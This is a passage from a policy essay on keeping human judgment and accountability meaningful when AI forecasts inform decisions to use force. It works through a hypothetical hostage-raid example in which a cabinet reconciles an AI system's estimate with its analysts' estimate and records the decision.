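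Bessent's rule identifies who gave the order. It does not require that person to know whether the forecasting system has any track record on such questions, or to have time to doubt the forecast. Erskine and Davis warn that governments may build deference into their procedures, such as by cutting the time for checking a prediction. A president with three minutes to read a forecast and approve an order would still satisfy the rule.

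Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who spoke at the same conference as Tetlock, wants prediction to go "up to the point of decision", followed by "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts. The most important word is "meaningful", and a written estimate with reasons is one way to show that the judgment took place.

Mitja Sienknecht, another contributor to the policy report, proposes adding an oversight body of technical, legal and ethical experts to advise on decisions to use force. Such a body could catch a badly framed question and help where a flaw in the system leaves nobody clearly at fault. It would also give a leader one more adviser to blame, unless its advice were recorded on the same page as the leader's own reasons.

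### 35 percent from the system, 60 from the analysts

Suppose a cabinet is considering a raid to free twelve hostages. Before seeing any estimates of its chances, the prime minister values success at 60 and failure at −40, compared with waiting, and so writes down that the raid must have more than a 40 percent chance of success to be worth ordering. The AI system then estimates a 35 percent chance, and the government's analysts estimate 60 percent. The raid's expected value is −5 using the system's estimate and +20 using the analysts'.

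On the American scale, the raid is "unlikely" to succeed by one estimate and "likely" to succeed by the other. The average, 47.5 percent, is a "roughly even chance", which matches neither estimate.

The cabinet should first check that both estimates are about the same event. If the system counted only a rescue of all twelve as success and the analysts also counted a rescue of nine, they may not disagree. Suppose they do mean the same event, but the analysts have an informant's report that the system never saw. To explain the whole gap, that report must turn odds of 35 to 65 into odds of 60 to 40, so it would have to be about 2.8 times as likely to arrive if the raid were going to succeed as if it were going to fail. Ministers can ask whether one informant's report is that strong. Staff can also give the report to the system and run it again, if secrecy allows.

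If the gap remains, the cabinet has to decide how much weight to give each estimate. The combined figure stays above 40 percent unless the system's estimate gets more than 80 percent of the weight. If events the analysts rated 60 percent likely have happened only half the time, ministers should count this forecast as 50 percent, and giving the system's estimate two-thirds of the weight would then be enough to stop the raid.

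The prime minister gives the analysts somewhat more weight, arrives at 50 percent and orders the raid. The page might read:

| Entry | What the cabinet records |
|---|---|
| Event | At least nine of the twelve hostages out alive within 24 hours |
| Threshold | 40 percent, written before the estimates arrived |
| AI system | 35 percent, the average of 20 runs; public sources only; no record on raids |
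| Analysts | 60 percent, individual estimates from 45 to 70, written before they saw the system's figure |
| Main reason for the gap | An informant's report that the guard has been halved |
| Prime minister's estimate | 50 percent; the report is credible but comes from one person |
| Dissent | The defense minister accepts 35 percent and would wait |
| Reason to cancel | The informant misses the next contact |

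If the raid fails, critics can attack the threshold or the trust in a single informant. The prime minister has to answer for both, and the analysts have to answer for the informant. The record also includes the AI system's 35 percent estimate, which will be damaging, and the reason for setting it aside. If the cabinet had recorded only "a roughly even chance", each minister could have picked whichever estimate made the best excuse.
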